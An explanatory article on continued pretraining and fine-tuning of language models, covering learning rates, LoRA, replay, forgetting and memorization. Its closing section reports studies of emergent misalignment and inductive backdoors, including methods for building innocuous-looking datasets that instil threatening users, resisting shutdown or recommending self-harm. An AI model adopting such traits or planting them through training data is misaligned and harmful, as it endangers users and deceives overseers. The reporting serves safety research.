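Wang and colleagues express this choice as a weighted sum of the two changes in loss, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a run raises the general loss by 0.19 nats and lowers the domain loss by 0.40. With equal weights the sum is about −0.1, so the run is worthwhile. With a weight of 0.8 on the general loss the sum is about 0.07, and the developer would do better with a lower peak rate, a shorter run or no continued pretraining at all. The best peak rate falls as the weight on the general loss grows.

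They also found that the loss on other kinds of text, including arXiv papers and Stack Exchange pages, was close to a fixed weighted sum of the general and domain losses. The loss fell on text similar to the new corpus and rose on text similar to FineWeb. They caution that this may not hold for highly specialized corpora.

Someone using an open model usually doesn't know its pretraining data or its past learning rates. Wang and colleagues therefore used a public collection of web text as a stand-in for the old corpus, treated $S_1^{\text{old}}$ as another constant to fit, and assumed that the model's developers had annealed the rate to zero. They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with legal text and a peak rate of 0.00002. Constants fitted to the early steps predicted the run's later losses well. Someone fine-tuning an open model can therefore run a short trial on the actual corpus and use the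 fitted equation to compare longer runs and other peak rates before paying for the full training.

Supervised fine-tuning also gives evidence about the learning rate, although it usually involves much less text. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, noticed that many studies reporting severe forgetting had used rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002, and compared these with 0.000001. They fine-tuned models on two datasets. MedCalc has 10,100 training examples that ask for a medical calculation based on a patient note, with the reasoning written out. ESCI has 49,000 examples that ask how well a product matches a search query. They measured general ability by averaging scores on arithmetic, programming and following instructions.

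Training at the lowest learning rate usually preserved more general ability, and the model did about as well on the new task. On MedCalc, full fine-tuning at that rate gave these results, in percent.

| Model | Medical calculations | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 78.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 67.3 |

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, tested for comparison, kept the models closer to their starting points, but the averaged models scored only 14 to 26 percent on the medical task. Compared with the general scores in the table, averaging raised the two Qwen models' scores by less than a point and Gemma's by 9 points. A low learning rate therefore seems to have preserved general performance well in the Qwen models and less well in Gemma. In a few cases, a low rate also left a noticeable gap in performance on the new task.

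Lin and colleagues support the result with an upper limit on forgetting. If training has to lower the loss on the new task by $D$, and $\delta$ is the effective size of each step, the general loss rises by at most

$$k_1 D + k_2 D^2 \delta$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps reduce the second part but leave the first unchanged, which is consistent with some forgetting remaining at the lowest rate. A lower upper limit doesn't guarantee less forgetting, however, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

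According to the analysis, the largest step that keeps forgetting within a given limit also depends on how many tokens in each example the model initially gives a very low probability. If each example has four times as many of these tokens, that step is half the size. The results on ESCI fit this. When the training responses contained only the answer, a rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001, but when they also contained the reasoning, which adds more unlikely tokens, the lower rate did better. A corpus full of unfamiliar names and jargon may therefore need a lower rate than one in a familiar style, though Lin and colleagues did not test raw text.

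The two accounts differ on whether many small steps are better than a few large ones. In the equation of Wang and colleagues, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the shift, $S_1^{\text{new}}$, unchanged. The advantage of a low rate would then come mainly from moving the model less. Lin and colleagues' limit allows for less forgetting at a low rate even when the model learns the new task equally well. One could test which account is right for a particular corpus by training longer at the lower rate and comparing general loss between the runs at the same domain loss.

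A learning rate copied from another project can be misleading, because the amount of text, the batch size and the model all affect how large a rate is in practice. Wang and colleagues used 0.0002 for their own models and 0.00002 for Llama 3.2 1B, while Lin and colleagues considered 0.00002 high for models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Short trials at several rates, each about three times the last, are safer. The developer can plot the general loss against the domain loss for each trial and look for the point beyond which a higher rate improves the domain loss only slightly.

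### Starting before the learning rate has decayed

A fully annealed model usually has the lowest loss at the end of pretraining but may not be the best starting point for further training. Wang and colleagues define a model's loss potential as its final learning rate in pretraining divided by its peak rate, so the potential is 1 if the rate never decayed and 0 if it decayed completely.

They started training on the new corpus either at the learning rate pretraining had ended with or at 10 percent of the pretraining peak, which they describe as the more common practice. They then lowered the rate to zero. In both cases, models with a higher loss potential reached a lower domain loss.

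This follows from the equation for two reasons. A model with a high potential still has most of its annealing left, and annealing on the new corpus lowers the domain loss more than annealing on the old one did. The model also trains at higher learning rates for longer, which increases $S_1$. With a fully annealed model, the developer first has to raise the learning rate again, which reduces $S_2$ and temporarily increases the loss. Much of the later annealing only makes up for that increase.

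With the constants in the worked example, lowering the learning rate from 0.0002 to zero improves the general loss by at most 0.263 × 0.2, or about 0.05 nats. That is useful, but much smaller than the largest possible shift of 0.265.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers of open models release a version with a high loss potential. Some already release intermediate checkpoints. For OLMo 2, the learning rate fell to zero during midtraining, so a checkpoint from before that stage should have a higher potential than the final base model. But it would lack what the model learned in midtraining, including most of its progress in mathematics. A developer who needs those abilities has to weigh them against a better fit to the new corpus. The equation also predicts that a lower potential is better when preserving the general loss matters most.

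An organization that updates its own model repeatedly can avoid fully annealing the learning rate between updates. In *Beyond Cosine Decay*, Singh, Janson and colleagues (2025) found that "infinite" schedules worked better than repeating a cosine decay for each new dataset. These schedules hold the rate constant while new data arrives. When the organization needs a finished model, it anneals a copy and continues the main run from the unannealed version.

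### Models that have already trained for very long

More pretraining normally gives a better base model, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that it can give a worse model after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining on the same instruction data, choosing the learning rate separately for each. The model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on some reasoning tests. The 3-trillion-token model performed about as well as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

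This comparison doesn't separate the effect of more training from that of a lower learning rate, because all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run and the later ones had both. The later checkpoints had lower loss potential, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this alone would make them adapt less well.

Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then fine-tuned the models on arithmetic, code, question answering and classification. At any fixed fine-tuning learning rate, perplexity on the original web text rose more in models that had been pretrained longer. At high enough rates, this extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining, so perplexity on web text after fine-tuning first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer. Adding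 random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them produced the same pattern.

A simple linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its training task one at a time, strongest first. In the analysis, a feature it hasn't yet learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't distort it. Suppose a weak feature has strength 1 in the old task and 3 in the new one. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, its error on the old task from that feature is $1^2 = 1$ before and after fine-tuning. If pretraining continues until the network has learned it, the error falls to 0, but fine-tuning then moves the feature to 3 and raises the error to $(3-1)^2 = 4$.

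This agrees with Lin and colleagues that a lower learning rate limits the damage. Springer and colleagues add that such a rate may be too low to learn the new task well. When they chose the rate that gave the best fit to the new task, perplexity on web text still eventually got worse with longer pretraining for four of the six datasets, including arithmetic and code. For two of the six, both of them classification tasks, the fit to the new task got worse with longer pretraining.

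Springer and colleagues' finding agrees less well with Wang and colleagues' equation. The equation does predict that the same run will raise the general loss more in a model with longer pretraining, since that model has less left to gain from further training. In the table, 10,000 steps raised the loss by 0.193 nats for the model with more pretraining and by 0.083 for the other. But the equation can't produce the reversal that Springer and colleagues observed, because its shift is the same from any starting point, so the model with more pretraining always ends with the lower general loss.

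The difference may come from annealing. Wang and colleagues found equal shifts when they branched from models still training at a constant learning rate, while Springer and colleagues fine-tuned fully annealed models. Once weights have settled into a narrow minimum of the loss, moving them could do more harm. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

It is also unclear how much the problem affects larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no reversal in the 7-billion-weight OLMo with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. In OLMo-1B, it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or some 2,500 per weight. If the reversal depends on that ratio, a model with 7 billion weights would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, so some models in common use may be close. This is a rough extrapolation from one model and doesn't justify choosing a weaker base model.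 For a small model with very long pretraining, though, it is worth trying lower learning rates and, if the developers have released earlier checkpoints, including one in the comparison.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

While the learning rate limits how far training moves a model, LoRA restricts the directions of that movement. LoRA adds the product $BA$, scaled by $\alpha/r$, to a frozen weight matrix. For each token, $A$ reduces the matrix's input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into a change in the output. However long training lasts, this change can depend on only $r$ combinations of the input. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

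In Llama 3 8B, each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) includes a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 weights. Full fine-tuning changes all 58.7 million of them. For the same matrix, LoRA with a rank of 32 trains 32 × (4,096 + 14,336) numbers, about 590,000, or 1 percent as many. With a rank of 256, it trains about 4.7 million, or 8 percent.

Whether LoRA is enough depends on how much the model has to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, using both instruction data and billions of tokens of raw text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned the new subject much less well than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's other abilities. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow.

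*LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss on small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that it had enough capacity for the data and was applied to all the layers. People had often applied it only to attention, the part of each layer that combines information from different positions. This did clearly worse, even when the rank was raised to match the number of trained weights. When the dataset was too large for the rank, LoRA learned less from each example than full fine-tuning did. It also performed worse with very large batches, and a higher rank did not fix that.

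The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparisons that use the same rate for both can mislead. Lin and colleagues included LoRA in their medical experiment at 0.000001, the rate that suited full fine-tuning. LoRA averaged 18 percent on the medical task, compared with 53 percent for full fine-tuning. This difference may be mostly because LoRA had barely trained. But too low a rate can't easily explain why LoRA's general score for Gemma fell to 12 percent.

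The Swedish news models also used the same peak learning rate for full fine-tuning and LoRA. If LoRA's best rate is normally ten times higher, the shared rate was either high for full fine-tuning or low for LoRA. Training each method at its own best rate may remove some of LoRA's advantage in that study.

The 2025 result may not apply to continued pretraining, because it concerns instruction and reasoning data. A raw corpus of several billion tokens contains far more to learn, and Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in that setting. For a few million tokens of forum posts, LoRA on all layers is a reasonable first choice. For a large archive whose facts the model should learn, a developer should compare full fine-tuning with high-rank LoRA, after tuning the learning rate for each. If doubling the rank noticeably improves LoRA's domain loss, the original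 rank was too low.

### Which layers to train

The results for attention-only LoRA suggest that the feed-forward blocks matter a great deal for learning new text. They don't show whether early, middle or late layers need to change most, which may depend on the corpus.

The first and last layers may matter more than the middle ones for adapting a model to a new language. *Language-Specific Neurons*, a 2024 study of several multilingual models, found that the neurons that respond mainly to one language are concentrated near the input and the output. This fits the idea that early layers convert words into a partly shared internal form and late layers convert it back into a particular language. But the study measured activity in existing models, not how much the weights change when a model learns a new language.

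A developer can measure that change directly after full fine-tuning. For each weight matrix $W$, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A matrix that changed a lot isn't necessarily important for the new corpus, since some changes have little effect on the output. To find out, the developer can restore one layer at a time to its original weights and measure both losses again. If restoring a layer lowers the general loss and hardly raises the domain loss, the model is better off with the original layer.

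Layers that matter little for general text are natural candidates for training. ADEPT duplicates such layers and trains only the duplicates. The duplicates make the model slightly larger and slower, and the developer needs a sample of general text to decide which layers to duplicate.

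## Limiting forgetting and overfitting

A model trained for a long time on a small corpus starts to overfit, which means it memorizes the corpus and gets worse at predicting new text from the same source. It also forgets some of what it knew about other text. A lower learning rate or LoRA can limit both problems, but may also limit what the model learns from the corpus. Stopping at the right point and mixing in a little general text usually interfere less with that learning.

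### The U-shaped validation curve

The loss on the training text keeps falling as training continues. The validation loss, measured on held-out text from the same source, falls at first and later rises.

Suppose half of all ferries leave at noon and half at dawn, but the only notice in the training text lists a noon departure. The table shows invented probabilities for the token after "The ferry leaves at". The held-out loss is the average loss over new notices, half of which list a dawn departure.

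| Stage of training | Noon | Dawn | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Early | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Later | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Much later | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

Early in training, the model learns when ferries leave. After that, it learns only the wording of this one notice, and its confidence in that wording leads to a high loss whenever a new notice has "dawn" instead. By the last row, the held-out loss has returned to its starting value, although the model's most probable token is still correct half the time.

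Loss and accuracy can therefore give different stopping points. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment in which perplexity on the test set rose to 16 after 20 passes over the training data, while accuracy stayed above 70 percent. A developer who needs only the model's top answer might accept the higher perplexity. If the model generates text by sampling, validation loss is the better guide because the probabilities affect which tokens are chosen.

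The number of passes before the loss starts to rise varies a lot. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy and memorization, reports that the loss on a set of essays reached its minimum between the fourth and eighth pass for a model with 70 million weights, but at the first or second for one with a billion. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-weight model on corpora of about 300 million tokens, and its loss began to rise after roughly five passes. A pass count copied from another project is therefore a poor stopping rule. It is safer to measure the validation loss several times per pass, save the model each time, train a little beyond the apparent minimum in case it is noise, and keep the version with the lowest loss.

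Stopping at the lowest validation loss is harder with a learning rate that decays to zero, because the developer has to fix the length of the run in advance. The developer can first find the minimum with a constant rate, then repeat the run with a decay that ends near that point. The final loss should be measured on a separate set of held-out text, since the lowest validation loss is probably partly due to luck.

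Stopping at the bottom of the curve is best only for the target corpus. The loss on general text normally rises throughout the run, so someone who also cares about general ability may want to stop sooner.

### A law for forgetting

The most systematic measurements of this rise are in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, by Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025). They pretrained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on general web text. They then fine-tuned each one on 12 kinds of text from the Pile, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. Replay made up 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5 percent of the training text. They measured each of the 1,500 runs when its validation loss was lowest.

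For each kind of text, they fitted an equation for the general loss after fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{general}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + B\rho)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of distinct tokens in the target corpus, $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $\rho$ is the share of replay. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. A larger corpus causes more forgetting because the model trains for longer before it reaches the minimum, so its weights change more. A larger model forgets less. Replay has the same effect as making the model larger, and $B$ sets the strength of that effect.

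For code from GitHub, $A$ is 85, $B$ is 1,512, $\alpha$ is 0.61 and $\beta$ is 0.33. With 109 million weights, 30 million tokens and no replay, the middle term is

$$85 \times \frac{(3 \times 10^7)^{0.33}}{(1.09 \times 10^8)^{0.61}} \approx 85 \times \frac{293}{80{,}000} \approx 0.31 \text{ nats per token}$$

With 1 percent replay, $1 + B\rho$ is about 16, so the model forgets as little as one 16 times its size would without replay. The middle term is divided by $16.1^{0.61}$, or about 5.5, and falls to 0.06. The same calculation for other kinds of text gives these results.

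| Target corpus | Rise without replay | Rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GitHub | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Generated mathematics problems | 0.86 | 0.03 |

The choice of corpus greatly affects how much a model forgets without replay, but has very little effect with replay. Stack Exchange, the closest of the 12 corpora to forum posts, causes about two and a half times as much forgetting as Wikipedia. None of the 12 is a news archive.

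The constant $E$ adds about 0.05 nats to every figure, and replay doesn't remove it. Bethune and colleagues explain that training on general text alone would also cause this rise, because their learning rate for fine-tuning was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and undid some of the annealing. Including $E$, the total rise for GitHub falls from about 0.36 to 0.11 nats. Their description of 1 percent replay as enough to prevent forgetting slightly overstates the result for a model this small.

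The fit is good, with an average error of about 0.5 percent of the general loss. If that loss is around 3 nats, the error is about 0.015 nats, so the benefit of replay is only a few times larger than the error for Wikipedia but much larger for GitHub. Equations fitted to models of up to 334 million weights and corpora of up to 3 million tokens also predicted the general loss of the larger runs to within 0.83 percent, so someone planning a large run could use small ones to predict its loss. But the largest model tested had only 1.27 billion weights, and all the models were pretrained on about 100 tokens per weight. Current small models have been pretrained on far more, which Springer and colleagues' results suggest makes them easier to damage.

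Replay at this rate requires surprisingly little text. In one run with 1 percent replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of general text when it reached the minimum. Longer runs need more varied text, however. When the researchers used only a small sample in a long run, the model saw the same text many times, overfitted to it as well, and forgot more.

### Why so little replay can work

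Mixing in one general document for every 99 from the new corpus can be enough to limit forgetting, probably because most general text doesn't look like the corpus, so the two rarely push the same predictions in different directions.

Suppose each training document comes from general text with probability $\rho$ and from the corpus otherwise. The ideal model for this blend is a mixture of two predictors, like the mixture of kinds of text described earlier. If $g(x)$ and $c(x)$ are the probabilities that general text and the corpus, respectively, produce the context $x$, its weight on general text is

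$$w(x) = \frac{\rho\, g(x)}{\rho\, g(x) + (1-\rho)\, c(x)}$$

The weight $w$ depends on each source's share of the training text and on how likely the context is in each source. If a context is 1,000 times more likely in general text than in the new corpus, then with 1 percent replay $w$ is $10/(10 + 0.99)$, or about 91 percent. The table gives $w$ for other cases.

| Times likelier in general text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
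|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.8% |

If the tokens of a passage are on average 0.5 nats more likely under general text than under the corpus, the ratio passes 1,000 after 14 tokens. Over a general document, the ideal model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of general text by at most $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats, which is less than 0.005 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. On a corpus document, the excess over a perfect predictor of the corpus is at most 0.01 nats in total.

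Without replay, $w$ is zero everywhere, and the model's predictions outside the corpus depend entirely on spillover from it.

The argument requires each document to come wholly from one source and the replay text to resemble the general text the developer cares about. It also requires the model to have enough capacity, and train for long enough, to get close to the ideal. Real models fall short of this. With 1 percent replay, the middle term for the model with 109 million weights was still 0.03 to 0.06 nats, around ten times the limit for a document of 1,000 tokens. The argument also doesn't explain why larger models forget less. Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models have to divide a limited capacity between the two kinds of text.

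The argument also describes only where training would end up. During training, the gradient on the logits grows with the gap between the model's predictions and the text, so replayed documents hardly affect a pretrained model at first. If the model's predictions for those documents start to drift, their gradients grow and counteract the drift.

When a short prompt is equally likely in both sources, general text contributes only 1 percent of the model's prediction, so the model will probably continue the prompt in the style of the corpus. Average loss on long documents barely reflects this, because most of their tokens have plenty of context. Testing short, neutral prompts would reveal it. If the corpus style is unwelcome there, starting every corpus document with a fixed marker should help, since the model could then use the first token to distinguish the two sources.

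### Replay can also improve the fit to the corpus

Replay need not worsen the fit to the target corpus, even though it takes training steps away from it. In the Apple experiments, the share of replay hardly affected the lowest validation loss, and a little replay sometimes lowered it when data was scarce. The Swedish news models also did better on journalistic tasks when their training data included general text.

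Liu and colleagues tested this with code. They pretrained small models on 128 billion tokens in three ways. One version used only web text, one switched to 20 percent code early on, and one switched to code alone for the last part of training. They then fine-tuned all three versions on Python functions. The table shows the losses after fine-tuning.

| Model | Earlier training | Python loss | Web text loss |
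|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Web text only | 2.656 | 6.152 |
| 70M | 20% code | 2.504 | 6.032 |
| 70M | 100% code at the end | 2.530 | 6.109 |
| 160M | Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 160M | 20% code | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 160M | 100% code at the end | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The mixture was best on both measures at both sizes. More code can't explain this, because the mixture contained roughly 23 billion tokens of code, against 45 billion for the version that ended on code alone. But it also introduced code much earlier, after 12.6 billion tokens instead of 83 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. Timing clearly mattered, because when Liu and colleagues varied both when code was introduced and its share of the data, 80 percent code worked best early in pretraining but did substantially worse than 10 percent near the end. Even the best web text loss in the table corresponds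 to a perplexity of about 160, so these tiny models had forgotten a great deal in every case.

Kotha and Liang (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They pretrained a model with 150 million weights on web text, then fine-tuned it on 4 million tokens of target text. To compare replay with a strong baseline, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for ordinary fine-tuning. They also shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same. They measured data efficiency, which is how many times as much target text ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same validation loss as fine-tuning with replay. With the best share of replay, data efficiency was 1.87 for instruction data, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

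Researchers also tried replay on Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained it on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying general text raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2 percent. When they trained it to navigate websites from human demonstrations, replaying ordinary instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percent. Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, so in both cases they replayed public data instead, as most developers would have to.

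Kotha and Liang conclude that replay helps most when the target text was rare in pretraining. Their best evidence is that the benefit disappeared when they moved three quarters of the target text into pretraining. The comparison between subjects fits this conclusion less well, since code was the furthest from the web text but gained the least from replay during fine-tuning.

It is less clear why replay helps the target at all. They found a brief instability at the start of fine-tuning that replay slightly reduces, and they suggest that replay also makes the model less likely to overfit to a few noisy examples. With replay, the model needs more steps to get through the same amount of target text. A 20 percent share means 1.25 times as many steps. For a small corpus the extra training is usually manageable, and it makes sense to try a few shares between 1 and 20 percent and compare both losses.

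### Introducing the corpus during pretraining

An organization that trains its own model can include the target corpus in pretraining. Baek and colleagues, at the data company DatologyAI, argue that this often works better than saving the corpus for fine-tuning. They use the term "finetuner's fallacy" for the belief that fine-tuning is the cheapest way to specialize a model.

Researchers pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, with one of three specialist corpora making up between 0 and 5 percent of the text. The corpora covered music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens each. They then fine-tuned every model on its corpus until the test loss stopped falling. Mixing the corpus into pretraining lowered the final loss by 2.0 percent for music, 1.5 percent for proofs and 0.8 percent for chemistry. These differences are small, but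 for music the mixed model matched the best result of ordinary pretraining with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. For proofs, the mixed model beat a model three times its size that had seen the corpus only in fine-tuning.

The mixed models also forgot less. They started fine-tuning with a lower loss on the corpus and had less left to learn. At 5 percent, a model had already trained on the corpus about 33 times in pretraining, yet it overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model training on the text for the first time. Baek and colleagues think the general text around each specialist document keeps the model from memorizing that document.

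Replay during fine-tuning did not make up for the late start. With the music corpus, 10 percent replay helped the ordinary model, but that model still did much worse than a mixed model without replay.

Mixing the fine-tuning corpus into pretraining can cause overfitting when the corpus is very small. Even at 0.1 percent of 200 billion pretraining tokens, the model sees a 3-million-token corpus 67 times and overfits before fine-tuning begins. Adding a 30-million-token corpus at 1 percent during only the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than adding it from the start, but the same schedule still repeated a 3-million-token corpus too many times.

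Few people who fine-tune can afford to repeat pretraining. Baek and colleagues estimate that pretraining the smaller model costs less overall than fine-tuning one three times larger only after the smaller model has processed about a trillion tokens in use. The late version is more realistic for someone with an open model and a moderate budget, because it needs only a further run on general text with a small share of the corpus.

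Early exposure to the corpus may also help if the model will be trained further, for example by instruction tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed varying amounts of a music corpus into pretraining, trained each model on that corpus until its loss stopped improving, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. All the models had nearly the same loss on music before the chemistry stage, but those with more early exposure retained more of what they had learned after it. Replaying general text during the music stage also helped the models retain music knowledge. A developer who plans further training should therefore measure loss on the corpus after the final stage, since models with similar losses before that stage may differ afterwards.

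### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Measuring forgetting directly requires general text or benchmarks that cover whatever the developer wants to keep. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposed that forgetting can be predicted without such data, from the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models measured on the new task.

Their main evidence comes from a small image classifier. They pretrained it on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even number counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways, some much closer to its original predictions than others. A simple curve based on the divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes explained 34 to 58 percent,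 depending on how they measured those changes.

They also constructed the set of correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, which suggests that the divergence contributes to forgetting. For a language model with 3 billion weights, the same kind of curve explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

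In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship. They trained two instruction-tuned models on three tasks, using reinforcement learning and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between divergence and the drop in other abilities was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27 percent of the variation. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting for every model and task. But between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of six comparisons.

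Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different tasks. One model trained on arithmetic puzzles had a divergence of about 71 and forgot nothing, while another trained on exam questions had a divergence of 3 and lost 14 points on other tests. A given divergence evidently doesn't correspond to the same amount of forgetting on every task, so a developer should compare divergences only between runs on the same corpus.

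Neither study used a raw corpus, and the replay results are a reason to doubt that the prediction would hold for one. Adding 1 percent of general text barely changed the fit to the target corpus in the Apple experiments, so the model's divergence from the base model on that corpus probably barely changed either. Yet forgetting fell by a factor of five for GitHub, before adding the constant term. Measurements on the corpus alone would not have shown this drop. Divergence on the corpus may help to choose between learning rates when no general text is available, but measuring the loss on a few million tokens of general text takes little compute and shows forgetting directly.

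### Verbatim memorization

A model can also memorize passages from a small corpus and reproduce them word for word. This matters most when the corpus contains private details or text that belongs to someone else.

The usual test gives the fine-tuned model the first $k$ tokens of a training passage and then takes the most probable token at every step. If the output contains the rest of the passage exactly, the passage is $k$-extractable. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) turns this into a rate that a developer can compute after every pass:

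$$\text{memorized} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of } k\text{-extractable passages}}{\text{number of passages in the corpus}}$$

Running the same test on held-out passages shows how often a model completes a passage correctly without having trained on it. *FictionalQA* (2025) does this with documents about invented events. Before training, the models reproduced the last 50 tokens of almost none of the documents. After repeated passes over the training documents, they had memorized those documents' endings but still reproduced almost none of the held-out ones.

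Stopping training when validation loss is lowest doesn't prevent memorization. On one of the datasets in *TRAP*, validation loss reached its minimum within the first pass or two, when memorization was already rising. In two runs of a billion-weight model on the essays, the validation losses after the first and second passes differed by less than 0.02 nats, but the amount of leaked text differed by about a factor of two. When two versions of a model have such similar validation losses, the earlier one is the better choice for a sensitive corpus.

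Repetition within the corpus also affects which passages the model memorizes. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compares passages that a Pythia model memorized with passages it learned in otherwise similar ways but did not memorize. Eight-token sequences from the memorized passages occurred far more often elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Removing near-copies should therefore reduce memorization as well as protect the held-out loss. It won't remove stock phrases shared by otherwise different documents, such as forum signatures, but memorizing only those does little harm.

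Later training may not erase what a model has already memorized. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines a model called Comma and a later version trained further on a new mixture. One third of that mixture came from the Common Pile, Comma's original training collection. When prompted with the beginnings of documents from this collection, Comma produced a run of at least 50 tokens from it in 13.6 percent of its outputs, and the later version did so in 11.4 percent. Replaying text from the same collection probably helped preserve what Comma had memorized. Someone who needs to keep a passage out of a model's output should remove it from both the corpus and the replay text before training.

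## Checking for changes outside the subject of the corpus

Loss on general text measures forgetting, but it may not reveal new behavior in the model's answers. If a fine-tuned model gave dangerous advice in one answer out of 50, its loss on web pages would probably look normal. Such behavior can appear on subjects that the corpus never mentions. For example, training on ordinary tweets raised Llama's psychopathy score.

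### Old bird names and insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the clearest case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4.1 on about 200 short exchanges. In each one, the user asks for a species of bird and the assistant gives a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. Afterwards, the model answered more than half of a set of unrelated questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

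*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduces a related result from the same work, using Qwen3-14B. The training data only pairs numbers with places, such as 91 with Danzig, the German name for Gdańsk. The trained model brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted.

Betley's team had earlier trained models to write code with security holes and found that the models also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight Olmo model on bad medical advice, and only about 4.5 percent of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned.

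### A search for datasets with side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like these. In November 2026, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at the AI research group Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley released 6,575 more, described in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm and answering like a person from the nineteenth century, and searched for datasets that would cause each one while looking like ordinary training data.

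They searched in four ways. In the first, a language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets. The program generated data from each description and trained a small model on that data. It then kept the descriptions that worked best, changed them slightly and repeated the process. The second used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite real training examples. This model earned a higher reward when a rewritten example pushed the small model further toward answers that showed the behaviour.

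The other two methods used a teacher model that had hidden instructions to have the trait. One collected the teacher's responses to ordinary prompts and removed any that hinted at the trait. The other selected existing responses that became more probable when the teacher had those instructions.

Most of the resulting datasets had about 150 prompts with responses. The small model was Qwen3-1.7B, trained with LoRA. The search produced 9,119 candidates, and the researchers kept the 6,575 that still passed when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers. One dataset contains everyday questions with nothing about distress, but a model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

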